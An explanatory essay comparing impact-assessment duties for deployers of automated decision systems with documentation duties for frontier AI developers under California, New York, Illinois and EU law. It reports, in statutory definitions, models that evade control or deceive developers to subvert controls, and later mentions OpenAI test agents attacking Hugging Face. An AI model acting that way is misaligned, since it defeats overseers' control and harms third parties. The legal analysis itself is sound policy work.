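# What deployer impact assessments teach about documentation duties for frontier AI developers

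## What must deployers and frontier developers write down, and who receives it?

Employers, lenders, insurers and public agencies use automated systems to score, rank or filter people. Since about 2018, a number of governments have required them to document these systems, usually in an impact assessment that describes a system's purpose, its likely harms and the safeguards against them. American federal agencies have had to write similar assessments of the environmental effects of large projects since 1970, and European privacy law adopted the method before artificial intelligence (AI) law did. Lawyers call the organisation that uses a system on people the deployer and the one that built it the developer.

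A newer group of laws, the earliest from 2024, puts a comparable duty on frontier developers, the few companies that train AI models with more computing power than a legal threshold. Deployers write about discrimination and loss of privacy, which fall on individuals and happen often enough to count, while frontier developers write about mass-casualty weapons, large cyberattacks and models that escape control, for which no such count exists.

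Both duties rest on the expectation that a company required to write down its risks will look for them, and that someone else will read the result. The deployer laws are older, so their record is the obvious place to check whether this expectation holds. But that record has a major gap, because Colorado, which passed the most general duty on private deployers in the United States, repealed its impact assessment requirement in May 2026, before anyone had to write an assessment.

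### The deployer's documents

The Colorado General Assembly (2024) covered any "high-risk" system that made, or was a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision about a consumer. That meant decisions on education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. The deployer, or a contractor working for it, had to complete an impact assessment for each system, repeat it at least once a year, and do it again within 90 days after any intentional and substantial modification became available. It had to cover:

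- the system's purpose, intended uses, context and benefits;
- any known or reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination, and the steps taken against it;
- the categories of data going in, and the outputs;
- any data the deployer had used to customise the system;
- the performance metrics and known limitations;
- the transparency measures, including whether consumers learn that the system is in use;
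- monitoring and user safeguards after deployment.

All this applied only "to the extent reasonably known by or available to the deployer", which is a real limit for an employer that buys a tool from a vendor and never sees how it works.

Nobody outside the company would ordinarily have seen a Colorado assessment. The act required the deployer to keep it, with the records behind it, for at least three years after the system's final deployment. The attorney general could demand the assessment, and the deployer had 90 days to hand it over, but the act exempted it from the state's open-records law. Consumers would instead have received a notice before the decision and reasons after an adverse one, and the deployer would have published a general statement on its website. A deployer that discovered its system had caused discrimination had 90 days to tell the attorney general. Firms with fewer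 than 50 full-time employees were exempt from the assessment if they did not train the system on their own data and met some further conditions. A violation counted as an unfair trade practice, for which Colorado's consumer law allows a penalty of up to $20,000. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* moved the start date from 1 February 2026 to 30 June 2026, but the act was repealed before it took effect.

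New York City requires a much narrower document. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to employers and employment agencies that use software to score, classify or recommend candidates in a way that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. According to Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023*, they may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the preceding year, the results are publicly available, and the candidates or employees have been notified. In the audit, an independent auditor statistically compares how the tool treats different groups. Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the auditor divides the share of each group that the tool selects by the share for the most-selected group. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of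 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. For tools that produce scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The groups are defined by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

This law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without explaining the figure or describing any remedy, though discrimination law may still restrict its use. The employer must keep the summary of results on its website until at least six months after it last uses the tool, and must give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice. The city receives no copy of the summary. Penalties run from $500 for a first violation to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

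The Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2019) binds federal institutions that use a system to make an administrative decision about a client or a related assessment. Under the April 2023 version, a senior official, normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before the system goes into production and publish the final results on a government website. The assessment is a questionnaire whose score places the system at one of four impact levels. The level determines what else the department must do, for example how much expert review the system needs, what explanation a client receives and whether a human must make the final decision. In Colorado, by contrast, what a deployer wrote in its assessment did not affect its other duties.

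The Canadian directive also requires departments to test for unintended bias before launch, monitor outcomes, and revise the assessment on a regular schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes. It affects vendors indirectly, because the government must keep the right to access and test proprietary components for an audit, an investigation or a court case. Sanctions are internal to the government, and a department that ignores the directive faces whatever measure the Treasury Board (the cabinet committee in charge of government administration) considers appropriate under the Financial Administration Act.

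The longest-running and broadest of these duties comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. Since May 2018 a controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, has had to carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. Article 35 specifically includes systematic, automated evaluation of people that leads to legal or similarly significant decisions about them, which covers much hiring and credit software. The controller must describe the processing and its purposes, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people concerned and set out measures to address those risks. It must also take advice from its data protection officer if it has one, ask the affected people for their views "where appropriate", and review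 the assessment when the risk changes.

The GDPR does not require controllers to publish the assessment or, normally, to file it. Under Article 36, however, if a high risk would remain despite the planned safeguards, the controller must consult the national data protection authority before it starts processing the data. The authority then has eight weeks to give written advice, which it can extend by six. Fines for neglecting the assessment or the consultation can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

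California's deployer duty also comes from privacy regulation. Rules of the California Privacy Protection Agency, in force since 1 January 2026, require businesses covered by the state's consumer privacy act to write a risk assessment before activities including selling personal information, processing sensitive data and using automated technology for a significant decision such as hiring or lending. The business records the purpose, the categories of data, the benefits, the negative effects on consumers and the safeguards, and names the people who reviewed and approved the document. It must review the assessment at least every three years, update it within 45 days of a material change, and keep it for five years or as long as the processing lasts, whichever is longer. The agency does not routinely receive the full assessment. From April 2028 it will receive a yearly submission with the number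 of assessments, the data categories and an executive's attestation, and it or the attorney general can require a business to hand over a full assessment within 30 days. Businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess processing that began before the rules took effect.

### The frontier developer's documents

Frontier developers must write two documents. A safety framework is a standing policy that sets out how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it will do then, and who inside the company is responsible. It covers all the company's frontier models, current and future. A risk report covers a single model and records what the company assessed, what it found and what it did about it. These documents are the "frontier AI framework" and the "transparency report" in the American state laws, and the "Safety and Security Framework" and the "Model Report" in the European Union.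 The risk report is closer to an impact assessment, although the model's developer writes it rather than the deployer. The framework resembles the risk management policy that Colorado also required of deployers. A company can have an admirable framework and a thin report on the model it has just released, so judging one does not tell you the quality of the other.

#### California

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois later adapted its text, in long stretches word for word. It defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had gross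 revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Both the compute and revenue thresholds are disputed.

The documents concern catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines tightly. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of these forms:

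- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The act does not count falling share prices as damage. It also does not cover information that is publicly available elsewhere in similar form, or lawful activity of the federal government. The definition does not include discrimination, which is the whole subject of the Colorado assessment.

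A large frontier developer must write its safety framework, publish it, implement it and comply with it. The act lists ten topics. The company has to describe how it:

- incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice;
- defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
- applies mitigations on the strength of those assessments;
- reviews assessments and mitigations when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company;
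- uses third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
- updates the framework, and decides when a changed model needs a new report;
- secures unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model;
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
- ensures through internal governance that all this happens;
- manages the risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

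The act lists the topics a developer's framework must cover but leaves the content to the developer. For instance, the developer must describe its capability thresholds, but the act doesn't set any. John Bailey defends this general approach in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. But because breaking its own framework is a violation, a developer that promises more takes on more legal risk, and vague promises are the hardest to break. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

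A developer must publish the risk report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Every frontier developer must list its website, a way to get in touch, the model's release date, supported languages and types of output, intended uses, and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps they took under the framework, but the act does not require them to publish the assessments themselves. They may include all this in a longer document such as a system card, the technical description that AI companies commonly release with a model.

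SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a model used only by the company's own staff triggers no public report, however capable it is. Instead, every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The word "any" gives developers some leeway, because the duty to send a summary arises once an assessment exists, and the obligation to make one comes from the developer's own framework.

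Incidents have shorter reporting deadlines. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers actual harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by tampering with or theft of its weights. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Only this last kind of incident can occur before anyone is harmed. Members of the public can also report incidents, and the act protects employees who work on these risks if they report dangers or violations.

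Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public-records law. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must keep the redacted material for five years. SB 53 sets no general retention period for the test results and internal assessments behind the summaries, whereas Colorado would have required deployers to keep all records concerning each assessment.

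Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. The attorney general can sue over a missing or deficient document, a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or compliance, an unreported incident, or a breach of the developer's own framework. A false or misleading statement is exempt if it was reasonable and made in good faith. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish the basic report and disclose incidents, but it faces no civil penalty under this clause if it fails to.

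#### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, on 19 December 2025 and an amendment that replaced most of its text on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended law, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its thresholds, definition of catastrophic risk, list of ten framework topics and risk report contents all match California's. The framework requirements are nearly identical, though Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* treats them as fully identical. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California's describes how the developer "approaches" it, and a New York court might treat that difference in wording as meaningful.

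New York and California differ more in what happens to the documents. New York creates an office with power to write rules inside its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The office can require further disclosures, including that developers send it their frameworks, which California only requires them to publish. Developers must also send the office quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, unless it agrees to a different schedule. They must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it did.

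A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement names the company, its offices, major owners and contact people. The developer must renew it every two years and pay its share of the office's costs. The office publishes a list of those who have filed, so outsiders will at least know which companies accept that the law covers them. The penalty for late filing is $1,000 a day. For violations of the main duties, the attorney general can seek penalties only from large developers, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster points out that the RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions.

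#### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* followed on 6 July 2026. It repeats the thresholds, framework topics and risk report, and adds a requirement that the risk summaries be machine-readable. It takes the 72-hour deadline, the penalties and the disclosure statement from New York (with yearly renewal) and the whistleblower protections from California. Incident reports go to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect set a national standard, since no large developer will keep its models out of all of them.

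Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls a significant step beyond the other two states. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, a large developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance with the framework and reporting duties. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, if necessary on the developer's premises and without taking notes. The audit report must state whether the company has substantially complied, describe material deviations and assess the internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and it sends the redacted copy to the state. It keeps the full version for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five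 years.

An auditor under the Illinois act checks whether the company followed the act and the company's own framework. The act does not require the auditor to assess whether the framework is any good.

The framework and audit duties in the Illinois act begin in 2028. The act gives no separate date for the risk report, the incident reports or the quarterly summaries, so on a plain reading they begin with the rest of the law on 1 January 2027. Illinois would then require summaries of assessments made under a framework a year before it requires the framework. This should matter little for companies that already have a framework because of California's law.

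#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets a lower threshold and requires more documentation. Its chapter on general-purpose AI models has applied since 2 August 2025. Every provider of such a model must document its training, testing and evaluation, and keep this documentation ready for the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these companies. Providers must also give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, regardless of the provider's revenue. Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they will meet it. They must then evaluate the model, assess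 and mitigate systemic risks, protect the model against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

The Act leaves the form of these duties open, and the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice specifies it. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies must show it another way. Signatories write a framework with measurable risk tiers, the criteria for accepting a risk, the mitigations for each tier, and estimates of when a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far. At least once a year, they assess whether the framework is still adequate. Every signatory must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful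 manipulation. The American definitions have no counterpart to harmful manipulation.

The code's Model Report must contain much more than an American transparency report. The company must justify in detail, with safety margins, why the remaining risk is acceptable, and state the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. The AI Office receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, though a company that acts in good faith and sends an interim version may take up to 15 more business days. Companies update the report at least every six months for their most capable models, and they keep the supporting documentation for ten years. Initial incident reports are due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The public gets only summarised versions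 of the framework and the reports, and only as far as publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

For the first year, the AI Office could supervise companies but not compel them to act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself (with access to the source code if needed), and require a company to mitigate a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

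### The two groups side by side

| Law | Author | Subject | Reader | Trigger | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 act (never applied) | Deployer | Discrimination risk of one system or a comparable set | Attorney general, on demand | Deployment, then yearly and after major changes | Up to $20,000 per violation |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Independent auditor, for the employer | Selection rates by sex and race or ethnicity | The public | Use of a hiring tool, then yearly | $500 to $1,500 per violation |
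| Canada's directive | Federal department | Effects of one decision system | The public | Before production, then on schedule and after changes | Internal government measures |
| GDPR | Controller | Risk of data processing to people's rights | Data protection authority, on demand or if high risk remains | Before high-risk processing | Up to €10 million or 2% of turnover |
| California privacy rules | Business | Risk of data processing to consumers | State agency: yearly summary data, full text on demand | Before listed activities | $2,500 per violation, $7,500 if intentional, before inflation adjustment |
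| SB 53 | Frontier developer | Catastrophic risk | The public; Cal OES for incidents and internal use | Deployment, incident, each quarter | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (from 2027) | Frontier developer | Catastrophic risk | The public; office in the Department of Financial Services | As SB 53, plus a disclosure statement every two years | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois act (from 2027 and 2028) | Frontier developer; independent auditor | Catastrophic risk; compliance | The public; emergency agency and attorney general | As SB 53, plus a yearly disclosure statement and audit | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
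| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Model provider | Systemic risk | AI Office; the public in summary at most | Crossing the threshold, market release, incident | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |

### How far the deployer record can serve as evidence

Three of the five deployer laws have a track record. Controllers have written data protection impact assessments since 2018, Canadian departments have had to comply with the directive since April 2020, and New York City has enforced its audit rule since 5 July 2023. California's privacy rules are in force, but the agency will receive no submissions until 2028. Colorado's experience offers some evidence of how such a law fails politically, but none of how deployers behave under one.

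Colorado tried to make private deployers write an account of harms and safeguards across many kinds of decision, and none of the three working regimes quite does this. The New York City audit is furthest from it. An auditor computes some ratios, and nobody has to describe what the tool is for, what else might go wrong, or what the employer did about a bad number. If employers fail to post audits, that is good evidence about publication duties with small fines and no filing, but it is little evidence about whether writing a risk assessment changes what a company does. Unlike the other deployer laws, the city's law requires an outside auditor, and that requirement is a useful precedent for Illinois.

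Canada's assessment has nearly the right contents, but government departments fill it in, not private firms. A department has no competitors or shareholders, and only another part of the same government can punish it. It can publish its answers with little harm to itself, though its vendors may object. Canada's experience is therefore not a reliable guide to how well private firms would complete such an assessment. They might do worse without these advantages, or they might do better because a company facing a large fine may take the form more seriously than a department that expects no consequence.

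The data protection impact assessment is the closest match because private companies write it, in prose, about harms to people and the measures against them. It is limited as evidence because few outsiders ever read one. They learn about these assessments largely from enforcement cases, surveys and organisations willing to share theirs, none of which provides a representative sample. The assessment also concerns the handling of personal data, so a controller can complete it properly without establishing whether the system makes good decisions.

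Lessons from deployers apply even less directly to frontier developers, though part of the difference favours the frontier laws. Deployers are numerous, and many of them bought a system they cannot inspect. Frontier developers are few and built the model themselves, so they have less excuse for ignorance than a small employer does. But an employer can use a year of hiring data to check whether its tool selects fewer women, while nobody has a comparable record of catastrophes for checking a developer's estimate of catastrophic risk.

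The frontier laws have produced little direct evidence so far. SB 53 has applied for eleven months. Cal OES must begin its yearly anonymised reports on critical safety incidents on 1 January 2027, the same day the RAISE Act takes effect.

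## Who decides whether a company is covered?

Each of these laws binds only some organisations, and an organisation usually makes the first judgement about whether it is covered. If nobody else can check that judgement, a missing document proves very little. Researchers had this problem when they looked for the bias audits that New York City's Local Law 144 requires.

### The missing audits in New York City

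For *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers from Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute drew 391 employers at random from a list of 511, most of which had recently hired Cornell graduates. In October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, 155 student investigators looked for each employer's audit and its notice to candidates. They searched as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes per employer on its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The students recorded anything that might be relevant, and the researchers removed the false positives. Consumer Reports also emailed employers to ask what the search had missed, and found two more audits.

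In all, 18 employers had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice, and 11 had posted both. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 (about 5%) had an audit and 12 (about 4%) had a notice.

Local Law 144 applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, so it doesn't follow that 95% of employers broke the law. Under the city's rule, a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its score or ranking alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways. Suppose two firms license the same software for scoring applicants. The first needs an audit because it gives the score 40% of the weight, and an interview and a written test 30% each. The second doesn't, because it gives the interview 40% and the score 30%. The firms set these weights themselves, outsiders don't see them,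 and the law offers no formal way to challenge an employer's view that its tool is out of scope.

The researchers call the result null compliance: a document is missing, and an outsider cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or the law did not apply. They list seven possible explanations for a missing document. The employer may:

- use no such tool;
- not know about the law;
- have decided that its tool is out of scope;
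- still be waiting for an auditor;
- have an audit that it has chosen not to post;
- send its notices by email or post;
- have put the documents somewhere hard to find.

Only some of the missing audits are violations. The students found 18 audits among 391 employers, but nobody could tell them how many were required. Eighteen audits would mean 90% compliance if only 20 of the employers used a covered tool, but 9% if 200 did.

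Employers used their discretion. Of the 26 that answered the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, to comply with the law. That is a change in conduct, but it doesn't show whether applicants were treated more fairly.

The audits that employers did post were suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios fell below 0.8, the level that American discrimination enforcers commonly treat as a warning sign. In a companion study, Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed auditors, who said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fall below that level. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a clear motive to withhold a bad result. At $1,500 a day, the fine for a single continuing violation is at most $547,500 a year, while a bad ratio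 on a public website could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case.

The sample over-represents professional jobs, and the students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. A larger study could fix both problems but still could not show how many employers the law covers. The city could not easily find out either, because its enforcement relied on complaints, a method the state comptroller later criticised. The researchers recommend that the law cover any system that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the result, and that employers file their audits in one public repository.

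### What counts towards 10^26 operations

The American frontier laws use a numerical threshold to determine coverage, while New York City uses a description. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts the computing power used in the original training run and all later training toward its threshold.

Engineers commonly estimate the number of operations in the original run by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or fragments of words in the training text) and then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold. If the developer then used another 2 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, which has become a major part of training, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and the model would be a frontier model.

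An employer can leave the scope of Local Law 144 by changing how much weight its hiring procedure gives each factor, but a frontier developer has to train its model differently to get below the threshold for coverage.

Developers often train a model on text generated by another model, and SB 53 does not specify whether the operations used to generate that text count toward its compute threshold. The recitals of the EU's AI Act, which explain how to interpret the Act, include synthetic data generation in the count. Under a narrow reading of SB 53, a California developer could use a very large model to generate training text for a smaller one and count only the operations used to train the smaller model.

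The revenue test is easier to check, because companies keep audited accounts. It includes affiliates, so a company cannot avoid the threshold by putting its model in a subsidiary with few sales. But investment does not count as revenue, so a laboratory that has raised billions of dollars and sells nothing could train a frontier model without having to write a safety framework or summarise its catastrophic-risk assessments. The test also uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a company whose sales pass $500 million in March does not count as large until the following January. The California Legislature wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged in the act that their models might need further legislation.

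A company that has never trained, or begun to train, a model above the computing threshold has no duties under SB 53, however much it earns.

The European Union sets a lower threshold and lets the Commission make exceptions for individual models. A provider that notifies the Commission of a model above 10^25 operations can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. In doing so, the Commission considers factors such as the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions, and the legislature would have to enact them.

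### Who can check the count?

SB 53 does not require a developer to publish its operation count or send it to the state, so the attorney general would have to investigate the company to learn the count. This gives developers a form of the discretion that New York City's employers have. SB 53's rule is more precise, but the developer still holds the only evidence of whether it applies.

The legislature anticipated the problem by requiring a yearly review of the definitions. The California Department of Technology must consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The department took public comments until June 2026, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, also treat which companies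 to cover as a question California still has to settle.

European regulators are better placed to check whether a company is covered, because the AI Act requires providers to record the computing power used for training in their technical documentation, which the AI Office can demand. An official can start from that figure and ask for the records behind it.

The disclosure statements in New York and Illinois will identify the companies that accept that the law covers them, but the statements don't have to list each company's models with the operations used for each. An auditor in Illinois might notice that a company had wrongly left out a model, but only companies that already accept that the law covers them will hire an auditor.

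Voluntary oversight could fill part of the gap. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors. The evaluators would monitor several measures, including how Anthropic allocates its computing power. This allocation is different from the total computing power used for one model, but evaluators with this much access might be able to check both.

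### The Claude models below the threshold

Disclosures in December 2026 showed how much depends on training compute, a number that outsiders cannot see. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. His co-founder Sam McCandlish made the same point on the same day and said that outsiders generally overestimate the computing power behind Claude, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

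Anthropic's count appears to match the statute's on the most important point, the inclusion of reinforcement learning and other training after the original run. The evidence is second-hand: *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous backslashN, reports a clarification on Twitter that the figure includes this later training. SB 53 also counts the training of a "preceding foundation model", so the total for a model built on an older one includes the older one's operations. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), another Chinese report, describes Anthropic's figure as the computing power used in a single training run. If some Claude models continue from earlier ones and Anthropic counted only the newest stage, the legal total would be higher.

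SB 53 still covers Anthropic even if the counts match exactly. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above the threshold, and the word "most" suggests that some Claude models exceed it. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that these include the Mythos and Fable models and probably Opus 5.5, while several earlier Opus models fall below. But the duties apply to frontier models, so for a Claude model trained with under 10^26 operations, Anthropic does not have to produce a risk report or apply its safety framework, and SB 53 only encourages it to report incidents.

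Nesov's own estimates show how little outsiders can verify. He had estimated that the initial training of the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold. After Anthropic's statement, he revised his assumptions and concluded that some of those models probably used less than 10^26. Anyone who used his earlier estimate to decide whether Anthropic had to send California a report would probably have been wrong.

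Developers often publish reports for these models anyway, at least in the form of system cards. Anthropic has published cards with its major Claude releases for years, and when the legislature passed SB 53, it noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. SB 53 does not require a card to state whether the model is above the threshold, so a reader may be unable to tell whether the company published the card to obey the law or by choice. Outsiders also cannot tell whether Anthropic sends Cal OES internal-use summaries for models below the threshold, because those summaries are confidential.

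The difference will matter if a company stops publishing. If Anthropic released its next model with a thin card or none at all, an outsider could not tell whether it had broken the law. This is the same null compliance problem, but for individual models. The difference also affects accuracy, because SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk concerns frontier models. A misleading card for a smaller model would probably not violate the ban, though other laws might apply.

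There is no sign that Anthropic kept its models small to avoid regulation. According to IT之家, McCandlish attributes many recent gains to better algorithms and says that Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations since June 2026. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. Anthropic deserves some credit for candour in proposing a rule that it expects to burden it more than most of its rivals. McCandlish also says that an attack by OpenAI's test agents on the company Hugging Face fell outside regulation because the rules rely on the threshold. Pho (2026) also reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack.

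Lowering the threshold would be simple, and the revenue test would still protect small companies from the heavier duties. But the new threshold would become outdated if algorithms keep improving, since each improvement lets a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. McCandlish argues that regulation should also consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, but capability is harder to write into a statute. Kaplan discusses basing voluntary limits on AI development on pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Because pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do.

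### Models that stay inside the company

Even if a developer accepts that its new model is a frontier model, it does not have to publish a risk report until it deploys the model to a third party. Access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model does not count as deployment. A company could therefore use a model throughout its own business, and have outside testers examine it, for months before it had to publish a report.

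"Deployment" has almost the opposite meaning in the deployer laws, where an employer deploys a hiring tool by using it. Under SB 53, a frontier developer does not deploy a model when its own staff use it, even if they rely on it heavily to write code and run experiments.

The legislature narrowed the public duty late in the process. An analysis by the California Assembly lists amendments that removed risk assessments for internally used models from public disclosure and substituted confidential summaries to Cal OES. The act lists what a public risk report must summarise, but it lists no contents for the internal summaries. Cal OES must also restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. For a large frontier developer, the duties differ as follows:

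| Duty under SB 53 | Frontier model, released | Frontier model, internal use only | Model below 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Applies | Applies | Need not apply |
| Public risk report | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Summary to Cal OES | Required for any assessment of internal use | Required for any assessment of internal use | Not required |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Required | Required | Encouraged |
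| Whistleblower protection for risk staff | Applies | Applies | Applies |

The last row is broader because the whistleblower chapter's definition of catastrophic risk covers foundation models of any size, as long as the employer is a frontier developer. An employee who sees a serious danger in a smaller model can therefore report it with legal protection, even though the company has no duty to describe that danger.

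Important models already fall in the internal-use column. Kaplan published charts that include three unreleased Anthropic models, dated August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心, the November model scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Anthropic disclosed these models voluntarily, as SB 53 did not require it to tell the public that they existed, whether they are above or below the threshold.

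A company might also keep a model internal because it thinks the model is too dangerous to release. It would then never have to publish a risk report on that model. Withholding the model would reduce the danger from malicious customers, but the model could still evade its developer's control, or someone could steal it.

Publishing a detailed account of an unreleased model could help competitors or show thieves what is worth stealing. Confidential reporting to the state is a reasonable way to avoid this, but the state needs enough information to act on. Under SB 53, the state normally receives summaries every three months, and Anthropic's charts show three new internal models within about that period.

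The European rules have a similar weakness. The duty to notify the Commission depends on training, so the AI Office should learn about a large model before its release. But most other duties apply only if the company places the model on the EU market. The AI Act's recitals exclude a model used purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model used only for research inside a laboratory could fit that description.

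California may change both the scope and the trigger. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a November press release from the Governor of California, presented recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow. They also include independent safety testing during training, development and deployment, so outside testers would examine a model before its developer had decided whether to release it. These are proposals for new legislation. Until it passes, a developer's own operation count and its decision to release a model will determine whether California requires a public risk report.

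## When do impact assessments become box-ticking?

An organisation can accept that a law covers it, write the required document on time, and carry on as it would have anyway. Outsiders rarely see this directly, because they would have to know what the organisation would have done without the document. They can look for indirect evidence, such as whether the document came before the decision and whether anything depended on its result. Canada is the best place to look, because federal departments must publish their Algorithmic Impact Assessments, and each assessment's score determines which safeguards the department must adopt.

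### How the Canadian questionnaire works

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about the steps a department takes to manage it. The project team fills it in at the start of the design phase, when the result can still shape the system, and again before launch, to confirm that the answers describe what the team built. The department publishes the second version.

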